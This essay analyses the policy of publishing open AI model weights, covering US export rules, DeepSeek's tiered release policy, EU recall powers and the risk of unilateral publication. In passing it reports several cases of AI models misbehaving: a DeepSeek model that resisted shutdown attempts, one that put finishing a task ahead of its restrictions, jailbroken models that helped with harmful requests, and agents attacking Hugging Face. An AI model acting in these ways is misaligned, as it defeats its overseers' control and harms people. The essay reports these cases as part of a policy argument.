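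The Commerce Department's January 2025 export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful hosted models. It exempted published weights and any hosted model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open-weight release would have reduced the number of hosted models that needed a licence.

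Officials accepted that a licence is pointless for a file anyone can download. Their rule still left developers free to publish, because they judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply with it.

The new administration's AI Action Plan required federal testing of leading Chinese models. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models by running the published weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. When testers used publicly known ways to bypass safeguards, the DeepSeek models helped with harmful requests 95 to 100% of the time, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. The results came out in the autumn of 2025, when they could warn users but could not prevent the release.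 Downloads of DeepSeek's models had by then grown more than tenfold since January.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made the question urgent. In July 2026 reports suggested that some American officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights. They argued that open-weight models widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also said that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

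The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* pointed out that most of the big companies behind the letter had a commercial interest in open models. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The same article cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Both companies were under pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors.

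Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He agreed that dangerous ones may pose a higher risk than hosted models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not address that risk, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

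Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on publication, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He therefore wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on large-scale distillation. To reduce misuse by others, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or hosted.

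Of these measures, only the tests directly address the decision to publish. Amodei didn't assume that open-weight models would fail them. He rejected the letter's claim about defenders, citing biology as a likely counterexample, but thought tests before release should settle such questions. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global, which means China would have to take part.

The US government's programme for testing new models before release reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. If so, it omits the models that most need early testing, because a developer can still fix a hosted model if problems emerge after release. A practical reason for the gap is that the strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, which Washington can't order to submit to tests. Early testing is still possible, as AISI and CAISI showed by reporting results for Moonshot's K3 before the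 company published the weights. Neither institute had the authority to delay the release.

### Export controls and free speech

American export law is better suited to hosted models than to published ones. The government was able to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic still held the weights. Export regulations generally don't apply to unclassified software and technology that are already public.

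Officials could require developers to get a licence before publishing weights, but this would probably lead to a court challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a similar requirement for encryption programs. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed with him in 1999 that source code can be protected speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left room for the government to regulate what the code does.

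Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. Programmers write source code and read one another's to learn how a method works, but weights are produced by a training program, and nobody can read trillions of numbers as an explanation of anything. Researchers do publish weights to share results, though, so a judge might still see a ban on publishing them as restricting scientific communication. Even if courts treated weights as speech, they could uphold a narrow rule that addressed a serious and well-supported danger. Pre-release tests could provide the evidence of that danger.

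A licensing rule would also bind mainly American developers. The US government has more power over how people in the United States use a foreign model than over its developer. It could, for example, forbid American cloud companies to offer K3, but this would not affect anyone with a private copy.

### What openness is good for

People who depend on a model have good reason to want one that nobody can take away. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign customers lost them within hours because of a decision made in Washington. A company that runs K3 on its own machines can't lose it that way. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its March 2026 release, is based on DeepSeek's V3, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. If relations with Beijing worsened,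 Japan and Singapore might not get newer Chinese models, but they would keep the ones they already have.

Users can also correct a model they disagree with. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. Banks and other financial firms also increasingly want models they can adapt and run on their own premises.

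Openness also helps independent researchers. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, and it could be sure it had the same files as everyone else. The head of Fangcun AI, a company that assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1, makes the same case for open weights in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, because outsiders have limited access to the inner workings of hosted models. Fangcun found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it.

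Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. A company investigating an attack can run such a model on its own machines, so it does not have to send its security records to an outside AI provider. It also avoids the risk that a hosted model will refuse to analyse malicious code because the request resembles an attacker's.

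Most of these benefits don't require the newest model. A bank that wants privacy or a country that wants independence can do a great deal with an open-weight model that is a year behind the frontier. Defenders are the main exception, because they may face attackers with better models. Delaying publication would preserve much of the value of openness, provided the developer eventually published.

### The test of marginal risk

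Critics of restrictions also question how much danger publication adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, the extra harm people can do with an open model compared with existing technology such as hosted models and search engines:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

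"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed six steps for assessing how much risk an open model adds. An assessor first describes the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The assessor then estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences stop it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that an open model makes the harm worse, consider how easily people could defend against the added harm, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

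A study that shows only that an open model can explain how to grow a virus doesn't show that the model adds risk, because an attacker might find the same explanation with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research in 2024 was insufficient to determine this added, or marginal, risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They listed the inability to withdraw access as a distinctive property of open models, but argued that an irreversible release may still do little harm.

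The test is a useful corrective to alarming demonstrations, but the result depends on the starting point. Each published model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. If eight models in a row each raised expected harm by 10%:

1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.1

Each developer could truthfully say it had added only a little to the danger, even though the total would have more than doubled. Wallace and colleagues warned about this build-up.

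Missing evidence also has different implications for the two kinds of model. A developer who is unsure about a hosted model can release it cautiously and learn from what happens. For an open-weight model, it may be better to delay publication and run more tests first, which is worthwhile if:

chance the model is dangerous × chance that tests reveal it × harm avoided > benefit lost by waiting

Irreversibility alone doesn't justify withholding every model. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a year, so a three-month delay for testing costs $250 million. Suppose also that if the model is dangerous, publishing it would cause $100 billion of harm, and the tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 1%, waiting saves $500 million on average and is worth the cost. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting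 saves only $50 million, and the developer should publish without delay.

### China's change of direction

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). His government had good reason to like open weights, which let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence and gave China influence in countries that built on them. Other parts of the state were more cautious. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry linked sharing open models to compliance systems, while the national standards body began drafting rules for their release and reuse.

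In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson reported in November that language models officials considered "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. That same month the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

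If Beijing's final rules don't treat publication as an export, a company could avoid the ban by putting its weights on a public website. Treating it as an export would give Beijing control over publication, which the American rule of January 2025 did not restrict.

Chinese developers had already started to change what they published. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The warning gave the organisations some time to fix the flaws, which is also the purpose of Toner's adaptation buffer.

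Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Safety is only one possible motive for withholding weights. Alibaba, for example, can charge for a model that customers can't download. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thought Beijing increasingly saw hacking ability as a strategic asset, which it would want to keep from foreigners even if it used it itself.

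A government cannot get back copies of a model's weights once they are published, so it has reason to act beforehand whether it fears losing an advantage or fears a catastrophe. The Chinese measures are therefore fairly good evidence that officials and companies now take irreversibility seriously, but weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own use of such models.

Reducing a model's hacking ability is also a less certain safeguard than withholding the model. The head of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing material on offensive hacking from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk.

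### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's change was the most explicit. In an earlier document on how it trains its models, DeepSeek said that it publishes the weights of all of them under a permissive licence. In December 2025 Transformer criticised the company for releasing V3.2 without reporting any safety tests. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of an internal policy under which it might withhold a model's weights.

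The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx. The 12-page document it describes covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference sets, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models, and assigns it a separate level in each of the four areas, so a model could be at the lowest level for chemical and biological risks and the highest for cyberattacks.

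| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in the reference set | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies strict safeguards, tests the model with its guardrails off, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
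| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | DeepSeek may not publish unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which the company records internally |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L3, the company has to show that the risk remaining after safeguards is below that line by a margin. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

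DeepSeek's conditions at L2 account for the fact that users can remove a published model's guardrails. They require the company to test the model without its guardrails and to prefer safeguards that still work after release. OpenAI similarly attacked gpt-oss before publishing it, but DeepSeek has made such testing a standing rule.

However, the levels are relative, which is a serious weakness. Suppose that in July 2026 DeepSeek had a model that scored 30% on the hacking test ExploitBench, between GLM-5.2's 24.4% and K3's 32.2%, and that this test alone decided its level. Before Moonshot published K3, the model would have been at L2 and subject to that level's tests and approvals. Once DeepSeek added K3 to its reference set, the same model would have dropped to L1.

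A model at L3 can likewise fall to a lower level when hosted models improve. This might be reasonable for hacking if defenders have since used the better models to fix their software. It makes less sense for biology, where a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. The policy partly allows for this, since DeepSeek also records how much risk each release adds and how much has accumulated over successive releases. Recording accumulated risk addresses the objection to judging marginal risk alone, provided the company is willing to act on what it finds.

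Outsiders can't check the most important judgment, how large the safety margin must be, because DeepSeek makes it and keeps the record itself. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so the people approving a release work for the company that wants to make it. 程 also questions how anyone will quantify the margin.

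In the weeks before it published the policy, DeepSeek commissioned the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model and promised not to alter or veto the findings. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that this version was much safer than the April one, although it sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. The assessors also warned that skilled users could get around the safeguards responsible for the improvement, a warning that matters more than the improvement itself when a model's weights are public.

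DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to publishing weights and had not yet had to show that it would withhold a model it wanted to release, so the policy doesn't amount to a retreat from openness.

### Europe's power to order a recall

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand a recall after a model is published. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk that the Commission has found by evaluating the model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set these powers to begin in August 2026. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

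The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The definition doesn't require the measure to succeed, so a developer could carry out a legal recall while thousands of copies remained in use.

If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall K3, the company could close its download page, stop offering the model to Europeans, and tell the large businesses that have signed licence agreements to stop using it. Many would comply, especially those with offices in Europe and legal staff. Article 93 applies to the developer, though, so the Commission would need other powers against a website that offered a copy or a company that had built its own version. The Commission could do almost nothing about a file on a private drive. A Chinese developer with little business in Europe might also ignore any fine.

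The power to order a recall is much more useful before publication or in the first days of a staged release. A recall could work completely for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the power may be useful mainly as a threat that persuades the developer to test more before publishing.

### When one developer is enough

Even a careful developer can't control what its competitors publish. The capability available to everyone depends on the most capable model that anyone has published, so one company can raise it even if all the others hold back. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers producing formidable models with open weights. Companies can also change their policies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which used to offer its models only as hosted services, began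 publishing the weights of some flagship models.

If n developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a chance p of publishing it:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance that each developer publishes | With 3 developers | With 7 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |

If seven developers decide independently and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that at least one publishes is still slightly more than half. The developer that publishes may not be reckless, because if all seven estimate the danger honestly but make random errors, the one that publishes will probably be the one that underestimated it most. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse.

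Real developers don't decide independently, which can help or hurt. A Chinese export ban that covered publication could restrain all seven developers at once. But if one company published a dangerous model, that would raise the baseline in DeepSeek's reference set, and others might feel free to follow. Chip controls reduce n, the number of companies able to build such a model, rather than p.

The developer most likely to publish may also not be the first to reach a dangerous capability. Suppose four open-weight developers reach it 6, 8, 11 and 15 months after the hosted frontier. If only the last is willing to publish, the other three's restraint gives defenders 15 months instead of 6. Under Commey's formula, if defenders need about five months on average, this raises their chance of finishing in time from 60% to about 71%. The gain is modest because the formula assumes attackers may get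 a comparable model some other way.

Withholding a model can also slow competitors that are behind. Many companies build on published weights or train on the outputs of stronger models, so they lose a starting point when a leader keeps a model private. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. If American companies kept new models private six months longer, Chinese developers would have about six months' less recent progress to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could therefore slow down without losing as much of its lead as people often assume. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced plans to slow down on 1 December 2026, according to 程, so this estimate may soon be tested.

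It would be better still if governments agreed on what developers must test before they publish. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in late 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America and China would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Hoje Macau reported that neither government mentioned this in its statement afterwards.

None of this affects models that are already public. A hacker who finds K3.1 Pro less useful than K3 can go back to K3.
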